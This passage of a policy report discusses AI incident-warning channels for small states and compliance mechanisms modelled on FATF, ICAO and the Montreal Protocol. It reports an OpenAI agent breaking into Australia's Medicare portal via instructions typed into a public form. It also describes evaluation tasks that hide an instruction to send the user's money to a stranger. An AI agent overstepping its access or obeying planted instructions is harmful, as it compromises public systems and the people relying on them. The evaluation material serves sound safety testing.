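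Australia was unusually well placed to deal with the breach, as a close American ally with an AI safety institute and a 24-hour cybersecurity team. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive and described the breach in a speech at the UN, and that three other government systems might be affected. Even so, the agency was not the one to discover the intrusion, and its specialists needed five days from the email to confirm the fault.

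A state without such a team might have had no contact address for OpenAI to use. If the message had reached the five-person digital unit imagined earlier, someone who maintains websites would have had to decide whether it was genuine. A criminal could easily send a similar email to trick a worried official into clicking a link.

The breach also shows a gap in the protections described so far. The agent was internal and OpenAI had not sold it to anyone in Australia, so neither a procurement contract nor a product certificate would have covered it. California's law might not have required a report either, because it focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. So even a state that buys no AI needs a way to receive warnings.

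### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

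The public had learned of the problem three days earlier, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of its most sensitive networks to change to newer standards. At least one other company knew more. According to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026), the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote that his firm had been briefed but could not yet share the details.

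Britain learned of the encryption threat from the Americans through classified channels, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. He said the NSA should answer questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

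Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes EU government officials trying to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europeans to get the most important information late. The public accounts suggest that Cloudflare knew more than most EU governments, though some governments may have received secret briefings.

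For a state with neither a close ally nor a cryptographer, practical advice probably mattered more than the missing mathematics. Laos could not have repaired the algorithm, but it needed to know whether its digital identity cards and payment systems were at risk and what to do about them. Some of that advice was public. In a technical advisory, the NSA told administrators to list every algorithm their systems use, update their servers and replace certificates that depend on outdated methods. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, gives general guidance on keeping up as cryptography changes faster. A shared desk could have condensed this advice into one page for its members within a day, and added that the British and American authorities saw no immediate threat.

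The two cases need different remedies. Australia was the victim and could fix the portal, so it needed OpenAI to write sooner and to the right office. With cryptography, almost every country was a potential victim and nobody could warn them all confidentially, so most states needed clear public advice and somebody to explain it.

### The network that tests models together

Ten governments or their institutes already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it, like the American institute, dropped "safety" from its name. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The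 same ten were members when the network launched in 2024.

The network has published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean staff ran a pilot in November 2024. The next test covered ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, and found weaker safeguards outside English.

The third, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the testers assembled 158 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the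 user's money to a stranger. An agent that refused an innocent task failed it, so it could not score well by refusing everything.

Singapore tested two models on these tasks with simulated tools so that the agents could not do real damage. Two other models judged the results, and people who knew the languages checked the judgements. One of the judging models officially supported only English. A government that uses a model to save money on grading answers in Khmer should still expect to pay Khmer speakers to check the grades.

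Seah and colleagues focused more on how to test agents than on how well the agents did, and they identify the models only as A and B. This is reasonable for research, but a ministry reading the report cannot tell whether its own chatbot is one of them. The third test also left out Malay, so it covered no language native to Southeast Asia.

Kenya contributed ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and its staff checked the Kiswahili results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026) looked at every member's role in the three tests and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya had progressed from checking answers to writing tasks, but they found no record of it running a model. They classify its role as "extractive collaboration", in which a country supplies data or tasks while others control the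 computers and the rules.

The label seems harsh for an institute whose staff are credited as co-authors and whose tasks the other members used. Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, which they accept do not show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Their point still matters for other states. In the twelve African evaluation projects they also examined, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and access to models never became more than partly independent.

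Non-members can download the network's reports and its first guide to good practice, completed in July 2026, and use the free software from Singapore and Britain. They do not get the names of the models, and there is no public sign that they get early warnings. Members may not get many warnings from the network either. Of the two main host states, the United States did not take part in the third test and China does not belong to the network.

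A forum could still ask one of its own members to help. Six of the ten belong to APEC (Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States). Singapore also belongs to ASEAN, Kenya to the African Union and Australia to the Pacific Islands Forum. None of the ten belongs to CARICOM, which would have to ask a friendly outsider such as Canada. These states could pass on results they own, but not information that another government gave them in confidence.

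A forum can also trade test tasks in its members' languages for test results. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to provoke biased answers from language models. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam took part without belonging to the network. The exercise dealt with bias rather than fraud or hacking, but the same method would work for scams. ASEAN members could offer the network tasks in Khmer, Thai and Malay, and ask in return for results on the models their public services use, with each model named.

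### The newer channels

Governments announced several more channels in late 2026. Most are still too vague for a ministry to rely on.

| Channel | Who is in it | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's UN proposal, September 2026 | All UN members, if they agree | Common rules, testing standards and possibly a new institution | An agreed text and a date |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits, the US, China, Google and Meta |
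| Japan–ASEAN partnership, 17 November 2026 | Japan and ASEAN | Cooperation on AI safety and security | Published terms |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A yearly summary of the evidence | Urgent warnings |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | A yearly discussion | Power to make binding decisions |
| Guterres's call, 23 November 2026 | All UN members, if they agree | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Governments' agreement |

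The Paris Call is the most promising for warnings because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). A developer could keep its promise by alerting only the other signatories, so a small state should ask France whether it can join and who would receive the alerts. Without a deadline, OpenAI could also claim that an email sent after 83 days was an alert.

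Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced the partnership with ASEAN at a summit in Manila. She said it would address new dangers from the rapid development of AI, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN – Nhật Bản khởi động hợp tác an toàn AI* (2026). The terms are not public and may not be settled, so ASEAN officials may still be able to influence them. They could ask Japan's institute to share test reports with all eleven members and to forward warnings to the AI Safety Network once it opens.

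Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the country's proposal at the UN (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). Common testing standards would make it much easier for a ministry to use a foreign report, because it would know what "passed" meant, but they would not oblige anybody to send the report.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's annual report will give ministers useful background, but it will be far too slow to help during an incident. The Dialogue gives every state a seat, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It needs some goodwill between the United States and China, the two main host states, but the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests they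 are moving further apart.

UN secretary-general António Guterres told ASEAN leaders in Manila that developing countries must have a stronger voice in setting rules and building institutions for new technologies (Silvestre, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*, 2026). A week later he called for a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). African states needed almost nine years to bring a data protection treaty into force, so a global agreement with independent oversight by November 2027 looks very ambitious. A short agreement on who should warn whom would be a realistic first part of it.

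### A workable minimum

A forum can set up its own arrangements without waiting for the UN. It could agree one short text covering a contact in each country, a common form, severity levels, deadlines and confidentiality rules.

The contact should be an office with a deputy, because a named official may leave within months. Health ministries already work this way under the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, which require every country to name an office that others can reach at all times. For AI, the shared desk would keep the list of contacts, test it twice a year and give developers a single address for all its members. OpenAI's security team is more likely to keep one address up to date than eleven. Each member should also publish a way to verify messages, so that officials can tell real warnings from fake ones.

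The form should fit on a page. It would ask:

- what happened, when, and whether it is still happening
- which model was involved, including internal ones
- which countries and systems it affected
- what the recipient should do now
- what the sender does not yet know
- who may see the form, and whom to call

In 2025 the OECD published a longer common framework for reporting AI incidents. A forum could use its definitions and leave most of the optional fields for a later report.

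Severity levels let the desk distinguish minor incidents, such as a rude chatbot, from serious ones, such as an attack on a power station. The suggested deadlines below run from when the sender has good reason to believe an incident occurred, even if the investigation has barely begun.

| Level | Example | First notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | An agent is inside a hospital's systems and still active | 24 hours, by telephone | The affected state and the desk |
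| Serious | An agent broke into a government portal but has stopped | 72 hours | The affected state and the desk; other members after the repair |
| Warning | Tests show that a model readily writes scam messages in Malay | 15 days | All members |
| Lesson | A near miss, or a fault that somebody has already fixed | Next monthly summary | All members, and usually the public |

The middle two deadlines match New York's and California's. The EU's code of practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

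Under the 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. After the repair, the desk could have advised everyone else, for instance, to check whether their own statistics portals would carry out instructions typed into a public form. Other governments may well have similar portals.

The forum cannot impose the form or the deadlines on a company in San Francisco, but its members could write both into their contracts. The contracts could also require suppliers to report incidents with any of their models, including those the government did not buy. A developer that has signed the Paris Call would find it awkward to refuse a form that takes half an hour to fill in. Members could also ask the host state to forward reports that concern them.

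### Would wider sharing spread dangerous details?

Security officials have a good reason to limit who receives a secret, since every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each government had a 2 per cent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 20 per cent with eleven governments and about 98 per cent with all 193 members of the UN. Some governments might also use the secret themselves, because a flaw that lets an AI agent into a neighbour's tax office is useful for spying.

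This is a strong argument against sending the full cryptographic findings to every ministry in APEC, and doing so is unnecessary. Most recipients need to know which systems to check and what to do, and the NSA's advisory covered both without describing the attack.

Leaving out too much also does harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people panicked because they lacked solid information, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. That would also help small states, because an independent expert can explain a risk to Fiji without being anyone's ally. It is hard to say how much of the alarm secrecy caused, since news of a flaw in widely used cryptography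 would have frightened investors anyway.

Secrecy also protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, and Anthropic pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A state that receives no warning may remain exposed after an attacker works out the method independently.

Cybersecurity teams already use colour labels, known as the Traffic Light Protocol, to show how widely information may be shared. Red information is only for the people who receive it, amber is for those in their organisation who need it, green may circulate among colleagues in the field, and clear information is public. In the Medicare case, the technical description of the fault would have been red until Australia repaired the portal. The advice to check similar portals could have been green, and a short public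 account could have followed.

The sender should choose the colour, but every red or amber notice should have a date on which the sender must review the restriction, and should come with a green version with instructions on what to do. A member that leaks a red notice could lose access to red and amber notices for a year, but it should still receive green ones because its hospitals would need to know what to switch off.

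## Checking that members keep their commitments

A forum must find out who leaked a confidential warning before it can cut that member off. Many other AI commitments are just as easy to break unnoticed. For example, a government may promise that a doctor will always check its hospitals' diagnostic software, then lose the doctor to a private clinic and not tell the forum.

### From self-reporting to lost markets

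Self-reporting is the weakest way to check a commitment. Each member describes its own progress, as in APEC's voluntary AI reviews. This costs little, but a government can leave out whatever embarrasses it.

In a peer review, officials from other members read that account, visit the country and ask questions. African Union members have reviewed one another's governance this way since 2003. In 2007 the reviewers warned South Africa about growing hostility to foreigners. The government disputed the finding, and the reviewers had no way to make anyone act on it. In May 2008 mobs killed more than 60 people, most of them migrants.

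An outside audit gives trained inspectors a fixed list of questions and access to records. It is usually more consistent than peer review, because officials acting as peer reviewers may go easy on a country that will review their own next year.

Publishing a member's failures to keep its commitments adds pressure from voters, journalists and investors. Loss of market access is the strongest penalty, because foreign companies or governments then refuse some of the country's business. Both measures need reliable findings from a review or audit, or the wrong country will suffer. Legal disputes between governments, which DEFA allows, are a poor substitute because a neighbouring country is unlikely to start one over a hospital's software.

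### When it pays to keep a promise

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will keep a commitment if:

cost of complying < (chance of detection × penalty) + direct benefit

Suppose a small state has promised that doctors will check its diagnostic software. In this invented example, the doctors' time and training cost $60,000 a year, and catching mistakes saves the government $25,000. If other members discover that nobody is checking, the state loses outside help worth $100,000.

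Under voluntary reporting, the chance of discovery is perhaps 5 per cent, so the expected penalty for breaking the promise is $5,000. Keeping the promise avoids that penalty and brings a direct benefit of $25,000, but it costs $60,000, so the government breaks it. If auditors visit hospitals and have a 50 per cent chance of discovering the truth, the expected penalty rises to $50,000. Keeping the promise is then worth $75,000, which is more than it costs. The break-even chance of detection is 35 per cent.

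The government's third choice is to spend $10,000 on a written policy that nobody follows, which would satisfy auditors who read only documents. A journalist or nurse might still expose it, so the 5 per cent risk remains. The table shows the annual cost of each choice to the government, after subtracting any direct benefit.

| What the government does | Voluntary reporting | Auditors read documents | Auditors visit hospitals |
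|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Writes a policy that nobody follows | $15,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Has doctors check the software | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |

If reporting is voluntary, the government's cheapest choice is to do nothing. If auditors check only documents, the cheapest choice is to write the policy without having doctors check the software. Having doctors check it becomes the cheapest choice only if auditors visit. An audit of documents alone therefore changes what the government writes but doesn't make patients safer.

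A bigger penalty is a poor substitute for better detection. At a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $700,000, which other members would hesitate to impose on a poor neighbour. Nor would a bigger penalty help if the country has no doctors to spare. Lowering the cost of compliance is more promising. If shared training brought it below $30,000, the government would keep its promise even under voluntary reporting.

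### How the financial task force reviews a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but most small states belong instead to one of nine regional bodies, which assess them against the same 40 FATF recommendations. In January 2026, West Africa's body, GIABA (2026), issued procedures for its third round of reviews.

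Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, describe the steps. The secretariat agrees a timetable with the country at least six months before the visit. The team usually has five experts from other members, including a legal, a financial and a law enforcement specialist. They visit the country for about ten working days. They then spend at least 27 weeks drafting the report, taking comments from the government and outside reviewers, and meeting officials to settle disagreements. The full membership decides the final text.

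Under FATF (2022), reviewers rate a country on technical compliance, meaning that the necessary laws and institutions are in place, and on effectiveness, meaning that those laws and institutions work. They judge effectiveness against 11 outcomes. The country has to prove that it meets the standard for both.

A country that does badly enough, for example by getting the lowest rating on six of the 11 outcomes, normally has a year to improve. If serious gaps remain, it agrees an action plan and commits at a high political level to carrying it out. The task force then adds it to what outsiders call the grey list. Uganda went through the whole process and left the list in 2024. Its financial intelligence authority, the FIA (2025), explains that a listed country reports regularly to a regional group, and that members decide by consensus whether to remove it after a successful visit. If a country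 makes too little progress, the task force may publicly call for banks elsewhere to apply extra checks, and eventually for countermeasures.

Two of these rules would be useful to an AI forum. First, a country that refuses to take part or delays publishing its report also becomes a candidate for review, so it gains little by keeping inspectors out. Second, if the small group handling a case agrees on a proposal, the full membership can change it only by consensus. One friendly government cannot easily rewrite the findings, although public statements still need everyone's agreement. ASEAN could adopt a similar rule for its own reviews without giving up consensus.

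Under changes FATF (2024) announced, the process now gives priority to FATF members, most high-income countries, and countries with financial assets above $10 billion. It leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) acknowledged that low-income countries were over-represented on the list and that more than half of the countries then on it were in sub-Saharan Africa.

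FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June, including Haiti, Kenya, Laos, Papua New Guinea and Viet Nam. On 30 October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). FATF kept Viet Nam on the list and put the country on notice for slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

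### What the list costs

Foreign banks check a grey-listed country's payments more closely, or stop dealing with its banks, because their compliance systems rate the country as riskier. They do this even though the list does not forbid any transaction. Lagarda and Verastegui call this market enforcement, a term they take from earlier research.

Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and estimated that listing reduces inflows of money by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For an economy of $1 billion a year, that would be roughly $3 million to $6.5 million a quarter. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

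Other estimates vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, also found that capital flows fell after gray-listing. According to BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese news site, the average fall was 3 per cent of GDP for foreign direct investment and 2.9 per cent for portfolio investment. But several older studies found no consistent effect. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this to those studies' use of annual data, which can hide what happens around the date of listing. This is plausible, but a state should treat any single figure with caution.

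A fall in inflows can overstate the country's lost income, because some of the money may be loans that it would later have to repay. The harm still reaches people who had no part in the failure, such as an importer whose foreign bank closes its account. Some customers may also switch to informal transfers or cryptocurrency, which the study could not measure. Authorities find these harder to monitor, so a penalty meant to expose dirty money could make some of it harder to detect.

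### Sharman's evidence on crime

None of these estimates shows whether the rules reduce crime. J. C. Sharman, a political scientist who has studied that question for years, is sceptical. In a 2011 book quoted by WealthBriefing, he argues that the rules spread because they became "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have", not because they solved the problem.

The early blacklists support his account of the pressure. In June 2000 the task force named 15 "non-cooperative" jurisdictions, none of them a member, including Dominica, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Vincent and the Grenadines. It added Grenada in 2001, so four of the five Eastern Caribbean states that share a telecoms regulator had been on the list. By October 2006 all 23 jurisdictions it had named had changed their rules enough to come off.

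Sharman and the economist Percy Mistry examined Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu for the Commonwealth Secretariat in 2008 and judged that the international financial rules these countries had adopted had greater costs than benefits. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the rules, because it is fairly easy to count costs such as salaries but impossible to count the criminals the rules kept away.

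In a later experiment, Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson posed as customers and sent about 7,400 emails to firms in more than 180 countries, asking for help to set up a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International rules require such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, which had helped to write it.

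The experiment, published in 2014, is much better evidence than the number of laws passed, because it observed what firms did. Some firms did ask for documents, which would have forced a criminal to look elsewhere, so the experiment does not prove that the rules are useless. The task force has given more weight to effectiveness since Sharman's early work, though its ratings cannot prove that crime has fallen.

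In *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems* (2009), David Chaikin and Sharman also think that developing countries could get more from the systems they have already paid for. They call these systems a "luxury good" but point out that they give authorities much more financial information, which could help against corruption. An AI incident register might also have domestic uses. A government that sets one up to please its neighbours could still use it to find out why its benefits software keeps rejecting widows' claims.

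### How aviation scores its inspectors

Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether its member states can oversee their own airlines. Auditors work through several hundred questions on laws, technical staff, licences, aircraft maintenance and other subjects. The score is simple:

score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Pacific islands that share inspectors still receive separate scores. The world average score rose from a little over 60 per cent in the mid-2010s to nearly 70 per cent by 2023. Indonesia's score rose much faster, from about 45 per cent in 2014 to 80 per cent in 2017.

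ICAO can also publicly flag a serious safety concern. It did so for Thailand in June 2015, after an audit found that officials had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Thailand created a new aviation authority that year and made its international airlines go through certification again. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

Separately, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has checked since 1992 whether other countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO standards. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under American flight numbers. The FAA failed Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. In the meantime, Mexico changed its aviation law and hired more technical staff, but its airlines could not add flights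 to the United States while their American competitors could.

This kind of pressure works best on countries with something to lose. A state whose airlines do not fly to the United States, and do not plan to, has little reason to fear a bad rating. States that share a regulator also share the penalty if it fails, so when the FAA failed the Eastern Caribbean authority in 2020, the rating applied to all six states that use that authority.

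### Paperwork and safety

In October 2018, a year after Indonesia reached its 80 per cent score, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found faults in the maintenance, the crew's response and the flight-control software, which American regulators had approved. Better Indonesian oversight might have caught the maintenance faults, but it could hardly have found the design flaw, because Indonesia, like most countries, relied on the American approval. Similarly, a small state could do everything a forum asks of it and still suffer harm from a frontier model badly designed abroad.

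Adopting a rule, applying it and reducing harm are therefore three separate achievements, and each needs its own evidence.

| | Finance | Aviation | AI in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the rule | A law tells banks to identify customers | A law gives inspectors power over airlines | The ministry orders doctors to check the software |
| Applying it | Banks turn away customers who will not say who they are | Inspectors ground an unsafe aircraft | Doctors overrule the software when it is wrong |
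| Reducing harm | Criminals keep less of their money | Fewer people die in crashes | Fewer patients get the wrong treatment |

The grey list and the aviation score can both give states too much credit for having rules on paper. Reviewers can read a law more easily than they can check a bank's daily decisions. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that the grey list can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The aviation score gives a new manual the same weight as an experienced inspector if each satisfies one question. Suppose a state has 60 satisfactory answers out of 100, and half of the other 40 concern missing documents. A consultant could write those documents in a few months and raise the score to 80 without any additional aircraft inspections.

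Auditors can reduce this problem by observing what happens in practice. An AI forum could copy Sharman's email method at very little expense. The shared incident desk could send unannounced test warnings to its contact list and publish how many hours each reply took. Visiting hospitals would cost more, but inspectors could ask for the last ten cases in which a doctor overruled the software. If there are none, doctors are not checking the software's output, unless it has made no errors.

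A forum should be careful about ranking countries by how few incidents they report, because ministries will respond by reporting fewer. A member that reports 30 incidents may be much safer than one that reports none.

### What could play the same part for AI

Banks care about a country's grey-list status because they move money across borders every day. No comparable group of companies yet considers whether a government has kept its AI commitments. A forum would therefore need another incentive or penalty, and five are worth considering.

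| Incentive or penalty | Who controls it | Possible use | Would it be fair to states that did not write the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the most capable models | Developers and host states | Earlier access for members that keep warnings confidential | Doubtful, because a host state could add political conditions |
| Computing power | Host states, chip makers and cloud companies | Cheaper computing for testers, or limits on exports | Fair as help, but rarely as a penalty |
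| Public contracts | The members' own governments | Exclude suppliers that hide incidents | Mostly, because members write the conditions and the company pays |
| Development finance | Development banks and donors | Pay for staff in stages as they do the work | Only if it does not put unrelated aid at risk |
| Testing help | AI safety institutes, or a regional office | More language tests for members that report failures | Yes, if every member still gets urgent warnings |

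Access to models is the most powerful of the five, and the United States already decides which allies may use the models that are best at hacking. A small state could gain a lot from using such a model to find flaws in its own systems before criminals do. But cutting off a government's access for missing a deadline will leave both the government and the people who use its hospitals less protected.

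The United States has also shown how much control it has over computing power. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, then withdrew it in May before it took full effect. Importing countries had no vote on either decision. Chip limits are also poorly suited to enforcing commitments such as monitoring an incident mailbox, because a ministry that fails to do so seldom needs thousands of advanced chips.

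Development finance offers a discouraging precedent. Williams (2008) argued that Western states used development agencies to draw poorer countries into controls on money laundering, although it was very hard to find substantial evidence that laundering affected those countries' growth. A donor that wants AI safety could start by funding the incident officer, then release the next year's money once the officer has answered the test warnings. Cutting a loan for clean water would hurt people who had no influence over whether the officer answered.

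Of the five, only public contracts are directly controlled by states without an AI regulator. Contracts put pressure on suppliers, whereas the other four mostly put pressure on governments, so a forum could use contracts to enforce what companies promise. For example, if a developer concealed an incident, eleven governments could exclude it from their tenders for a year. The loss might be small for the largest companies, but other customers would notice why the developer was excluded.

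A forum has to decide whether its rules apply equally to powerful states. The Financial Action Task Force's money-laundering lists became somewhat fairer when it added two of its own members, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. For AI, the test would be whether a host state faced any consequence for failing to pass on a warning. No regional forum could do much to punish the United States or China, but it could publish when the host state learned of the incident and when it told the victim.

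### Training instead of penalties

Turobov and colleagues would rely on training and peer support rather than punishment, though they have no compliance figures to support this. Training makes commitments easier to keep, and may make keeping them more beneficial if officials learn to catch more mistakes. Fining a ministry that lacks trained staff would leave it with less money to hire them.

The best evidence that support helps members keep their commitments probably comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Since 1991, a fund paid for by richer countries has covered developing countries' extra costs when they replace harmful chemicals. When a country misses a target, a committee of ten governments normally agrees a plan with it to catch up, often with more money. By 2010, developing countries had ended almost all their use of CFCs, the best known of these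 chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol combines support for its members with restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty, and the parties can suspend a member's privileges. It also helped that governments could count the chemicals that factories made and traders imported, and that industry had developed substitutes. There is no equally good way to measure compliance with AI commitments, and a dangerous model is harder to replace than a refrigerant gas.

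A forum could test how much training speeds up members' responses to warnings. Suppose ten members set up contact points, but the forum can afford to train only five in the first year. It could choose the five at random, send all ten the same unannounced warnings, and compare how quickly they respond. Ten countries are too few for a precise estimate, but a large difference would be easy to see. If the trained contact points still left warnings unread for a week, the forum would know that it also needs to publish the response times.
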